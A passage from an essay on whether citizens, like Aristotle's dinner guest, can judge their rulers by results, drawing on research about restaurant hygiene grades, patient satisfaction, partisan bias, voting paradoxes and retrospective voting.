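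A single product usually has qualities of several kinds, and its user can judge some better than others. Aristotle's guest, eating at a restaurant, can read the price before he orders and is an excellent judge of the flavour. He is a poor judge of the hygiene. If the food poisons him, he finds out hours or days later, when he has eaten other things that might be to blame, and if he stays well, the kitchen may still be dirty. He can't judge what the dinner did to his heart, and will probably never know, because it is one of tens of thousands that he will eat.

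One guest learns little about a restaurant's hygiene from his own meals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dirty kitchen makes one diner in 100 ill and a clean kitchen makes one in 1,000 ill. Someone who eats at the dirty restaurant twenty times then has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, chance of never falling ill there, so most of its regular customers would recommend it in good faith. But someone who counted 10,000 dinners at each restaurant would expect about 100 illnesses at the dirty one and 10 at the clean one. Many users together can thus detect a quality that none of them could judge alone. This gives Aristotle's summation argument a new use, although someone now has to add up the users' results.

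Real diners seem to have been no better at judging hygiene. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of unsanitary restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but restaurants had not had to show customers the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections from 1996 to 1998 with quarterly sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants earned about 5 percent more with an A than with a B.

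Revenue responded to hygiene once diners could see a grade, so many of them had probably cared about hygiene all along but been unable to tell how clean a restaurant was. The broadcast may also have made them care more, which would explain part of the change. This is awkward for the user argument, because the diners were now relying on an inspector, who is an expert in something they could not taste.

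Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators often cited this figure in support. But the evidence for it is weak. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and that admissions were already falling from a 1994 peak. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The method also assumed that foodborne illness outside Los Angeles followed the same trend as other digestive disorders. When they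 dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the effect disappeared. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion by pointing to a marked decline relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded with a paper that questioned, in its title, whether grading in one county had immediately cut illness by 20 percent across the whole region. Their side has the stronger case, but it hasn't shown that the cards had no effect. In the working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader said that the improved research designs lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. The grade cards were themselves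 a product of government, and these specialists could not establish from hospital records whether the cards had made anyone safer.

### Sorting the products of government

As with the dinner, residents can judge some results of a city's water supply themselves. They can look up the price in advance, and they know at once if the tap runs dry or the water comes out brown. But they can't taste lead from old pipes, and it harms children gradually, in ways that parents can't easily separate from other causes. Residents also can't tell from using the water whether engineers properly strengthened a dam against a flood that never comes.

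People can judge much of the routine work of government by using it. They know whether the bus came, whether anyone collected the rubbish and how long they queued for a passport. They are far less able to judge work that protects them from rare disasters. The real test of a building inspector's work is a fire or an earthquake, which most buildings never go through. A country that nobody attacks may have deterred its enemies or had none who meant to attack. A quiet decade for the banks may be due to good supervision or to luck. Such protections are credence goods, and they include some of the most important things governments do.

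Even when people can judge a service by using it, each citizen uses only a small part of what the government provides. A woman knows when she has lost her job, but she learns the national unemployment rate from statisticians' figures. Many voters also have no experience of the service they are voting on. Prisoners know most about how prisons treat people, but many countries do not let them vote. People without children vote on schools. Voters without experience of a service are in the position of Lippmann's theatregoers, but their votes count as much as those of the people who use it.

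### What patients can tell

The objector in the *Politics* uses the doctor as his example, and one large study seems at first to support him. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. The patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these answers with the patients' use of health care in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, with deaths over an average of 3.9 years.

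After adjustment for age, income, illness and earlier use of care, the most satisfied quarter of patients had total health costs 8.8 percent higher than the least satisfied quarter, and prescription drug costs 9.1 percent higher. Their risk of dying was also 26 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 53 percent). Fenton and colleagues suggested that some doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do no good and occasionally do harm. If so, those doctors are acting like the cook in Plato's courtroom, who gives people what they enjoy whether or not it is good for them.

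A more innocent explanation is that very sick patients get more attention from their doctors, may well be grateful for it, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the analysis without the patients who had both poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. The association became stronger. This is a serious reply, but a survey can easily miss how ill somebody is. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider's letter to the journal, *Satisfied to Death* (2012), listed methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

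A reanalysis of the same survey, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, makes the innocent explanation more likely. The association held for deaths that medical care could not have prevented but was not significant for deaths it could have prevented. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was independently associated with mortality, and doctors would naturally spend more time with someone who is dying. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single answer is a weak guide to the care they received in the years before they died.

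Fenton's group later studied a larger sample of 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019). They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for social and demographic differences. A link appeared when they also adjusted for health, but only among women. They suggested that something about the more satisfied women might explain it, so the study doesn't show that pleasant doctors are dangerous.

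All of these studies also share a weakness as tests of the user argument, because they compare patients with one another. Testing whether guests can judge cooks requires comparing cooks. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, compared 100,743 American primary care practitioners. They used insurance claims to measure how much unnecessary care, such as scans for ordinary back pain, each practitioner's patients received. They took patients' ratings from a separate survey that included very few of the same people, so one person's illness could not easily affect both measures.

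They sorted the practitioners into ten groups by how much unnecessary care their patients received. The average ratings of any two groups differed by no more than 0.058 points on a ten-point scale on almost every question. The exception was waiting time, which patients who received the most unnecessary care rated 0.448 points lower than those who received the least. Practitioners whose patients got more useless care earned no better ratings, which is reassuring about Plato's cook, but patients did not rate them lower for it either. The patients noticed when they had to wait, but they seem not to have noticed wasted scans, just as Los Angeles diners had not noticed dirty kitchens.

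In other respects, patients' reports track the quality of care. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared patients' ratings of 1,390 American hospitals with safety grades from Leapfrog, an independent rating scheme. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average overall rating was 3.34 at hospitals with an A, 2.77 at those with a C and 1.57 at those with an F, although only seven hospitals had an F. When the researchers considered all the questions together, good communication by nurses was among the best predictors of an A.

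Patients cannot see a hospital's infection rate, but they can see whether a nurse answers the bell and explains what a pill is for. A hospital that does these things well may be careful in other ways too. *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, a 2026 systematic review, lends this some support. It covers 47 studies of how hospitals' working climate for staff relates to patients' experience. In 32 of them, hospitals with a better climate also gave patients a better experience, and only two found the reverse. However, Kang and colleagues could not adjust for how poor or how ill each hospital's patients were, and because the safety grades are public, some patients may have known their hospital's reputation before they rated it.

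### A test for results

These studies suggest a thought experiment that anyone can use to check whether users can judge a particular quality of a piece of work. Two groups of ordinary users each receive a version of the work without being told which one they have. The versions differ only in that quality, which is good in one and bad in the other. If the group with the good version would give the better report, users can judge that quality. By this test, users can judge whether a tap is dry or how long they wait, but not whether their water contains lead or a scan was unnecessary. One diner can't judge a kitchen's hygiene, but ten thousand might be able to if somebody recorded who fell ill.

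Users can fail the test by noticing nothing, or by noticing something and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, like the children in Plato's courtroom. Different reports from the two groups are therefore not enough to pass it.

Someone also has to know independently which version is better, and that usually takes an expert with a water sample or an inspection score. But experts don't have to check every judgement. Once engineers have checked a few hundred complaints about brown water and found most of them justified, the city can act on the next one without sending a chemist first.

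The wording of the question matters too. A patient can reliably say whether anyone told him what his medicine was for, but his opinion on whether it was the right medicine is much less reliable. His doctor should believe him when he says he still can't climb the stairs, but has good reason to check if he blames the tablets, because that is a diagnosis.

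## Must people agree on what the results are for?

Aristotle's examples assume that people agree on what a thing is for. People need houses for shelter, rudders for steering and dinners for eating, so a user only has to say whether the thing served that purpose. Similarly, when a patient tells his doctor that he still can't climb the stairs, both assume that the treatment should have helped him climb them. But two passengers who want to reach different islands may agree that the ship's rudder works and still disagree about whether the voyage was a success. Citizens who want different things from their city may likewise disagree about whether it has been governed well.

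Aristotle knew about such disagreements. In III.9, two chapters before the user argument, he reports that oligarchs want political power to go with wealth, while democrats want all free-born citizens to share it equally. The oligarchs would be right, he says, if people had formed the city to make money, because a partner who put in one mina of silver out of a hundred should not get the same share as the partner who put in the other ninety-nine. But he thinks both sides mistake what a city is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a city exists for the sake of a good life of noble actions, not to maximise wealth or to promote liberty and equality.

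Aristotle believes there is a right answer about what the city is for, but this doesn't help the user argument much. A juror who thinks the city exists to protect property will acquit a treasurer who protected property and neglected everything else. Aristotle would consider that verdict wrong, even if the juror had observed the results accurately.

Aristotle also says that people get justice wrong because they are judging themselves, and most people are bad judges in their own case. This can be reconciled with his claim that a guest can judge his own dinner if the two claims concern different questions. A guest may be an excellent judge of whether the meat is tough but a poor judge of how large his portion should be compared with his neighbour's. Much of politics involves the second kind of question, about how to divide things between people.

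In Plato's *Euthyphro* (7b–d), Socrates says that people settle disagreements about numbers by arithmetic, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing. The disputes that make them enemies, he says, are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad. An auditor can count the silver left in the treasury, but a jury can't determine from that count whether the city should have spent the rest on warships or on festivals.

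### Citizens choose the ends and experts choose the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that most citizens know too little social science to judge policies. He proposes that they choose society's aims and leave legislators and experts to find the means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, he and Sameer Bajaj argue for this division on the grounds that people come to understand values and their own interests in everyday life, and that choosing aims depends less on expertise than making policy does. Because Christiano's citizens set the aims in advance, they are more like Plato's flute-player, who tells the flute-maker what to make, than Aristotle's guest, who judges a finished meal.

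Citizens would still disagree about the aims. Christiano would have them vote, and decide how much of one aim to sacrifice for another when the two conflict. Suppose a majority chooses economic growth over clean rivers, and the officials deliver growth. A citizen who voted for clean rivers can confirm that the officials followed their instructions, but he is then judging them by an aim that other people chose. His experience of living beside the river, which gives him his authority as a user, has no bearing on that judgment.

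Aristotle's objector could also ask why ordinary citizens should choose the ends. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, think moral expertise is possible in a modest sense, since someone who knows the arguments and has time to think will probably reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't. Christiano can accept this, because his point is that people disagree so widely about values that there is no public standard for identifying the moral experts.

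A harder problem is that people can't choose ends sensibly without knowing about means. Jason Brennan, in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names the destination and leaves the sailing to the captain. The owner can tell whether he has arrived in Bermuda or in Haiti. Brennan doubts that voters can tell whether they have got what they chose, partly because results are so hard to trace to their causes. He adds that voters choosing between growth and the environment need to know how much of one they would have to give up for the other, which takes knowledge that Christiano says they lack.

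Whoever chooses the means also makes decisions about values. A ship's owner who asks to go to Bermuda has not said how much danger he will accept to get there a day early, so the captain decides that for him by choosing whether to sail through a storm or around it.

Such decisions arise even in work that looks purely technical. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, draws on an argument about inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Scientists who test a food additive never have conclusive evidence. If they demand very strong proof of safety, they will keep some harmless additives off the market, but if they accept weaker proof, they will let some harmful ones through. With the same data, they can reduce one kind of error only by risking more of the other, and they can't determine from the data which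 is worse. Experts sometimes make these choices without noticing, by building assumptions about values into their methods. *On elephants and octopuses* describes these assumptions, which a philosopher named John calls "as-if" value judgements.

The objection has limits, which Holst and Molander illustrate with the regulation of a toxin. Somebody has to decide which harms to count, whether it matters who suffers them, how much environmental damage to accept for economic reasons, and how many studies are enough to establish an effect. Those are partly questions of value. But once the public or its representatives have answered them, measuring the toxin's effects is a fairly technical job. Fjørtoft doesn't reject delegation to experts either, but he argues that they need more democratic guidance on values as the uncertainty grows and the consequences of error become more serious. An error matters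 little when, for example, a company is testing whether a red button gets more clicks than a blue one.

So citizens can leave the means to experts only if they also say which drawbacks and risks they will accept, and they often can't say this in advance. A man who votes for a bypass may not know how much he minds traffic noise until lorries pass his bedroom. Christiano's division leaves out something users can judge, since the man may have wanted the road and still have good reason to complain about where the engineers put it.

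People seem to judge experts partly by whose ends they serve. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) reports research across European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials but disapproved of their involvement in policy when it conflicted with citizens' interests and values.

Christiano originally thought it enough for officials to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens could tell. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, broadly agrees with him but thinks reliable experts are not enough. She persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence that officials are pursuing those aims.

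### Agreeing on evils

People who disagree about the good may still agree on what is bad. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that neither science nor pure reason could determine the ultimate ends of politics. He concluded, in a passage quoted in *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018), that argument could not always settle differences about the ideal state. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes his proposal that public policy should instead fight avoidable misery and leave the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. He thought people could more easily agree about existing miseries than about a society that nobody had yet seen.

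This suits the user argument quite well. An oligarch and a democrat who could never agree on the purpose of Athens could both condemn a grain official who let the city starve, and neither would need training to notice the famine. The economist Joseph Schumpeter generally had a low opinion of voters, but Christiano and Bajaj explain that he similarly thought they could remove politicians whose failures nearly anyone could see.

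The political scientist Donald Stokes described a similar agreement in elections. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), he distinguished position issues, on which voters want different policies, from valence issues, on which they all want the same result and ask which party is more likely to deliver it. One of his examples was corruption in the American election of 1952, which neither party favoured, so voters had only to decide which party they trusted to end it.

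People who agree that two things are bad can still disagree about how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other. In an epidemic, nearly everyone wants both fewer deaths and children in school. If a government closes the schools, it reduces deaths but children lose schooling, and citizens can disagree about its record even if they accept every figure in it. They still disagree about ends, because they differ on how many weeks of lost schooling a life is worth.

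Some people also benefit from an evil, as people with grain to sell do in a famine. After Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BCE, it helped a group of Athenian oligarchs take power, and they had less reason than other Athenians to regard the defeat as a disaster.

Socrates complicates the matter later in the *Euthyphro* (8b–e), when he says that nobody in court dares to argue that a wrongdoer should go unpunished. People argue instead about who did wrong, what he did and when. In the same way, a general on trial for losing a battle would deny that it was a defeat, or blame someone else, rather than argue that defeat is acceptable.

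Even without these problems, the agreement covers only part of what rulers do. Citizens can use it to dismiss a ruler who caused a catastrophe, but not to choose between two rulers who both avoided one. Voters in a reasonably well-run country face the second kind of choice at most elections.

### Counting votes without agreement

Perhaps citizens don't have to agree. Each could judge the ruler by his own ends, as diners who ordered different dishes judge the same cook, and the city could count the votes. Modern elections work roughly like this.

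The count can produce an odd outcome. Suppose five citizens judge three results of a ruler's term, and each citizen who is satisfied with at least two of them votes to keep the ruler.

| Citizen | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | satisfied | satisfied | dissatisfied | keep |
| B | satisfied | dissatisfied | satisfied | keep |
| C | dissatisfied | satisfied | satisfied | keep |
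| D | dissatisfied | dissatisfied | dissatisfied | remove |
| E | dissatisfied | dissatisfied | dissatisfied | remove |
| Total | 2 of 5 satisfied | 2 of 5 satisfied | 2 of 5 satisfied | 3 of 5 keep |

Each result looks like a failure to three of the five citizens, yet the citizens vote three to two to keep the ruler in office, and nobody votes against his own opinion. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who wanted to replace political parties with temporary leagues for single issues. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) examine related cases in which a group can reach one answer by voting on the reasons for a decision and another by voting on the decision itself.

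The gap can be wider than in this example, where 6 of the 15 individual verdicts are favourable. A ruler needs only a bare majority of citizens who are each satisfied with a bare majority of results, so the favourable share can fall almost to a quarter. With 101 citizens and 101 results, he stays in office if 51 citizens each like 51 results, even if all the other verdicts are unfavourable. In that case, 2,601 of the 10,201 verdicts are favourable, or about 25.5 percent. If the favourable verdicts are spread evenly across the results, at least 75 of the 101 citizens think any given result a failure. A ruler can also lose office even though about three-quarters of the citizens approve of each thing he did.

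A defender of the vote could fairly reply that nothing has gone wrong, because A, B and C each have a sensible reason to keep the ruler, just as a guest who enjoyed two courses out of three had a good dinner on the whole. But this changes what the vote means. According to the user argument, citizens are good judges of the work. The vote in the example shows only that most citizens were satisfied with most of the results, and a ruler would be mistaken to take it as approval of any particular result.

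The procedure also affects the verdict. If the five citizens sat as a jury at an Athenian audit and voted on each of the three results as a separate charge, they would condemn the ruler on all three charges, by three votes to two. In an election, they would each cast a single vote on his whole record, and he would stay in office.

The count also leaves out how much each result matters. The totals would be the same if D and E were starving while A, B and C were mildly pleased with a new theatre and a lower tax. If D and E belong to a group that loses every vote, the ruler has little reason to attend to them. Christiano and Bajaj point out that such a persistent minority can suffer even when the majority wants to treat it well, because the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. The minority's members then know better than anyone how the government has treated them, but their knowledge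 doesn't affect the outcome.

### Do partisans see the same results?

Unlike the five citizens, who valued the same results differently, supporters of rival parties often seem to disagree about what the results were. Larry Bartels, in *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002), reports a 1988 American survey that asked how inflation had changed during the eight-year presidency of Ronald Reagan, a Republican. It had fallen from about 13.5 percent to about 4 percent, yet more than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse.

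People's opinions of the economy can also change as soon as a different party wins the presidency. In the week before the presidential election of November 2016, the polling company Gallup found that 16 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats thought the American economy was getting better. In the week after Donald Trump won, the figures were 49 and 46 percent. The economy could hardly have changed so much in a few days, and Trump had not yet taken office. Part of the shift may have been reasonable, because "getting better" is partly a forecast and the election gave people new information about future policy, but that reasoning can't justify the answers about inflation under Reagan.

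But people may know more than they tell a pollster. Two teams tested this in 2015 by paying Americans for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about four-fifths. Prior, Sood and Khanna, in *You Cannot Be Serious*, asked about economic conditions and found that paying people, or just asking them to be accurate, cut partisan differences roughly in half.

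Apparently, many respondents had been expressing support for their party instead of reporting what they believed. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Schaffner and Luks (2018) found evidence of this. Soon after Trump's inauguration, they showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds there and at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration, and asked which contained more people. The answer was obvious, but 15 percent of Trump's voters picked the photograph with fewer people, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's.

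These experiments are only partly reassuring about voters as judges. Many of the people who took the money for "don't know" had been guessing in their party's favour. They did not know the result, so they had no basis for judging experts by it. Later work also finds more sincere disagreement. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let respondents look for information before answering. Payments narrowed the partisan gaps but did not close them, and they concluded that partisans sincerely adopt some false beliefs that favour their side.

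How people spend their money might reveal what they really think about the economy, but the evidence conflicts. Gerber and Huber (2009), in *Partisanship and Economic Behavior*, found that changes in consumer spending after presidential elections depended on a county's party loyalties, as if people believed what they told pollsters. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found large partisan shifts in expectations after the elections of 2008 and 2016, but no effect on household spending. The later result suggests that much of the change in reported optimism did not reflect what people really expected, at least in those two elections.

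Nobody pays voters to be accurate. A voter who knows that inflation fell can still vote as if it had risen, so the user argument requires citizens to be willing to report what they have noticed, as well as able to notice it. Athenian jurors swore to judge by the laws and by their most honest opinion, but the oath could not guarantee that they would.

Agreement seems to grow when results are bad enough. Bisgaard (2015), in *Bias Will Find a Way*, followed British voters through the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters of the governing Labour Party came to agree with its opponents that the economy had got worse. This supports Popper's and Schumpeter's hope that people can recognise a disaster together. But the Labour supporters also became less inclined to hold the government responsible for the economy.

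### When the ruler shapes the citizens' tastes

All these citizens have their own standards, whether or not they apply them honestly. The argument faces a more serious problem if the ruler gave citizens their standards, since they will then tend to approve of what he does, just as a guest whom a cook has fed only salty food since childhood will praise the cook's salty food.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People can likewise stop wanting what they can't have without deciding to, and Elster called the resulting wants adaptive preferences. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if those wants have already shrunk to fit what the society offers. He distinguished this process from deliberately learning to live with one's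 limits and from manipulation, since a ruler may profit from his subjects' resignation without having done anything to produce it.

Adaptation can affect even reports of evils such as illness. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), describes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said that they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and Sen did not believe that they were healthier. They had apparently come to expect so little that they no longer thought poor health worth reporting. A government that relied on their reports would have concluded that it was serving them very well.

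The opposite adjustment is also possible. Elster considered the suggestion that the Industrial Revolution raised people's hopes faster than their incomes, leaving them less satisfied even though they had more. Similarly, people may judge a ruler who gives them schools more harshly than they judged his predecessor, because they have learned what to ask for.

Aristotle wants rulers to shape tastes. As Lockwood notes, he makes education, and even the virtues of a citizen, depend on the constitution, so a democracy and an oligarchy should bring up their young differently. Such an upbringing helps a constitution survive, but it also makes citizens' contentment weak evidence that the constitution is good, since they would probably be content with whichever one they had been raised under.

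Complaints are again more reliable than reports of satisfaction. If a regime has taught people to be satisfied and they still say they are hungry, there is more reason to believe them. Some results also don't depend on anyone's taste. Calcutta's widows might have said they felt well, but a doctor could have weighed them, and a register would have recorded their deaths.

This matters more the longer a ruler has been in power. An Athenian market inspector held office for a year, so he could do very little to change what citizens expected of a market. His jurors had also bought fish under other inspectors and could compare them. People who have lived their whole lives under one ruler, with no news from abroad, have nobody to compare him with.

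## How can citizens tell whether the ruler caused the result?

An Athenian juror might correctly remember that fish was cheaper under the previous market inspector, but the new inspector may not have caused the increase. Storms might have kept the boats in harbour, or a war might have cut off a supplier. To judge the new inspector, the juror had to work out how much of the increase the inspector had caused. Political scientists call this attribution.

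In 406 BCE the Athenian fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, but the generals failed to pick up the men clinging to wrecked ships. The generals said that a storm had made a rescue impossible. The citizens in the assembly knew that the sailors had drowned, but those who had stayed in Athens could not tell how bad the storm had been. The assembly condemned eight of the generals in a single vote and executed the six who had come home. According to Xenophon, the citizens soon regretted it and voted to prosecute the people who had misled them.

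Aristotle's dinner guest can usually tell whether the cook caused the result. One cook makes the dinner in one evening, and little else can spoil it. A fishmonger may have supplied bad fish, but a competent cook would have smelled it. The guest often doesn't need to know whether the cook or the fishmonger was at fault, because he only has to decide whether to eat there again.

Jurors in an audit judge a person, so they have to ask whether that person caused the result. Judging the work is a sound basis for holding its maker to account only if the maker largely determined how the work turned out. A country's growth also depends on harvests, foreign demand, the central bank and the previous government, and its crime rate also depends on things like how many young men live there.

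### Voting on how things went

Retrospective voting means voting to keep or remove an incumbent based on how things went during the term. The American political scientist V. O. Key defended it in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966). He used polls from the presidential elections of 1936 to 1960 to compare voters who had switched parties with those who had not, and found that the switchers generally moved towards the party whose policies they agreed with. Key concluded that voters are not fools, and he thought they mainly judged what the government had already done.

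Morris Fiorina explained why this might be easy in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). Citizens may know almost nothing about a government's economic or foreign policy, he argued, but they know what life has been like while it was in power. He treated even party loyalty as a running tally of such experiences. To challenge this idea, Bartels reported how many Democrats thought inflation had risen under Reagan.

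Fiorina's voter can tell that a term went badly without knowing how to govern, much as Aristotle's guest can judge a meal without knowing how to cook. In *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews (2023) distinguish two ways voters can use that judgment. They can punish a bad term, so that rulers have a reason to do better, or they can treat the term as evidence of how competent the incumbent is. Punishment might improve a ruler's effort even if voters are often unfair, but voters can learn little about a ruler's competence from the term unless they can separate competence from luck.

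### What a voter would have to know

Jason Brennan thinks Fiorina's voter knows far too little to hold politicians to account. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that voters must know who was in power, what those people could have done, what they did and what happened as a result. They must also know whether the challengers would be any better.

If burglaries in a town fall by a fifth during a mayor's term, residents can see the drop without knowing whether she caused it. She may not control the police. Even if she does, she may have changed nothing, and burglaries may have fallen because people bought better locks. If her policy did work, another might have cut burglaries by half for the same money. A resident who votes for her because burglaries fell is assuming that she caused the fall and that another policy wouldn't have done better.

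Alexander Guerrero makes a similar objection in *Against Elections* (2014), arguing that elections hold representatives to account only if citizens can monitor and evaluate what they do. Many citizens do not know what their representative is doing or do not understand the issue, so they cannot tell whether the representative is serving them well. Well-funded interests do follow the details, and Guerrero thinks this lets them control policy. He would replace elected legislatures with assemblies chosen by lot, each responsible for a single area of policy.

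These objections are serious if a good or bad result is supposed to settle the question, but less so if it only has to make one answer more likely. A patient who gets worse under three successive treatments has some reason to change doctors, even if he has no idea what else the doctor could have prescribed. So it matters how much a voter who knows none of the causes can learn from a record of good and bad years alone.

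### What a four-year record is worth

Suppose results depend partly on luck, so that a good ruler has a good year with probability 0.6 and a poor ruler with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented). Before seeing any results, a voter thinks the ruler is equally likely to be good or poor.

A good year is 1.5 times as likely under a good ruler as under a poor one (0.6 divided by 0.4). Each good year multiplies the odds that the ruler is good by 1.5, and each bad year divides them by 1.5. After three good years and one bad one, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69 percent. Only the number of good years minus the number of bad years matters, so a ruler with twelve good years and ten bad ones would also have a 69 percent probability of being good.

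A judge who wants at least a 95 percent chance of being right, whether the ruler is good or poor, has to wait much longer. A lead of seven years gives 94.5 percent and a lead of eight gives 96.2 percent, so the judge needs a lead of eight. A good ruler gains a year with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, so his lead grows by an average of 0.2 years per year. When the judge stops, good years are ahead by eight in 96.2 percent of cases and bad years are ahead by eight in the other 3.8 percent, for an average lead of 7.4 good years. Dividing that by 0.2 gives an average wait of 37 years. By symmetry, the wait is the same for a poor ruler.

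Voters do not need to be 95 percent sure, though. If they think an unknown challenger is equally likely to be good or poor, they should keep an incumbent who is 69 percent likely to be good. Suppose they keep every ruler with more good years than bad in a four-year term, replace every ruler with fewer, and toss a coin when the numbers are equal. They will keep about 65 percent of good rulers and 35 percent of poor ones. After one election, the share of good rulers will have risen from 50 to about 57 percent, a modest improvement that requires no knowledge of policy.

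An audit could end in exile or death, and the same evidence is much too weak to justify those punishments. If a city exiled every ruler who had only one good year in four, nearly a third of the exiles would be good rulers who had been unlucky. Brennan's and Guerrero's demands are more reasonable for a court that punishes people than for an electorate that replaces them.

The example also makes judging a ruler easier than it is in practice, because it assumes that voters agree on which years were good, that a ruler's decisions take effect immediately and that each year's luck is independent of the last. A single recession can spoil three years in a row, and voters then learn little more about the ruler from those three years than they would from one.

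### Comparing a ruler with his neighbours

A voter can remove some of the luck from her judgment of a ruler by comparing her country with similar places, which is called benchmarking. If drought ruins harvests across a region, she can learn little about a city's ruler from its poor harvest, but she may learn a good deal if the harvest was much worse than in neighbouring cities.

Suppose that three-quarters of the year-to-year variance in the city's fortunes comes from causes it shares with its neighbours, such as weather and world prices, and the rest comes from local luck. Suppose also that both kinds of luck follow a bell curve, and that the city has so many neighbours that differences in their local luck and the quality of their rulers average out. Subtracting the neighbours' average then removes the shared luck and halves the typical size of the luck that remains. The good ruler who had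 a good year 60 percent of the time will beat his neighbours' average about 69 percent of the time.

| Good years out of four | Chance the ruler is good, judged alone | Chance the ruler is good, judged against neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 96% |
| 3 | 69% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% |
| 0 | 16% | 4% |

In the last column, a good year is one in which the city beat its neighbours' average. A judge who wants 95 percent confidence then needs to see four more good years than bad, which takes a little under ten years on average instead of 37.

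The neighbours have to resemble the city in the ways that affect the result. Comparing a fishing port with inland farming towns would control for the wrong causes and might introduce new ones. A ruler will also prefer the comparison that flatters him. If every ruler in the region is making the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

The user argument faces a further difficulty, because citizens' first-hand experience of their own government is most useful when they can compare it with life under a neighboring one, and few have lived under both. Apart from migrants and people near a border, they have to learn about the neighboring government from statistics or the news.

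It is uncertain how many voters make such comparisons. Mark Kayser and Michael Peress, in *Benchmarking across Borders* (2012), found that voters in a range of democracies responded to how their country's economy did relative to others. Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville later re-examined the evidence in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?* and found little support for that finding.

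### Droughts, sharks and football

Researchers can test whether voters discount luck by studying events that no ruler could have caused. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels reported that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. They call this blind retrospection because voters react to hardship without sensibly considering the government's role in it. They compared presidential votes with weather records across the twentieth century and found that very dry and very wet spells usually reduced support for the president's party, although the effect varied considerably between elections. They estimated that Al Gore, the incumbent party's candidate in 2000, lost about 2.8 million votes because of such weather.

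In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, so the deaths caused a sensation, and seaside resorts were 75 percent vacant in high season. President Woodrow Wilson was seeking re-election that November. Achen and Bartels compared his vote in each county with his vote in 1912 and found that he did about 3 percentage points worse than expected in the four counties that depended on beach tourism.

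Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, first looked for the same effect elsewhere, using all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that the president's party lost 0.5 percentage points at the next election in the county where an attack happened, but they could not distinguish this loss from zero.

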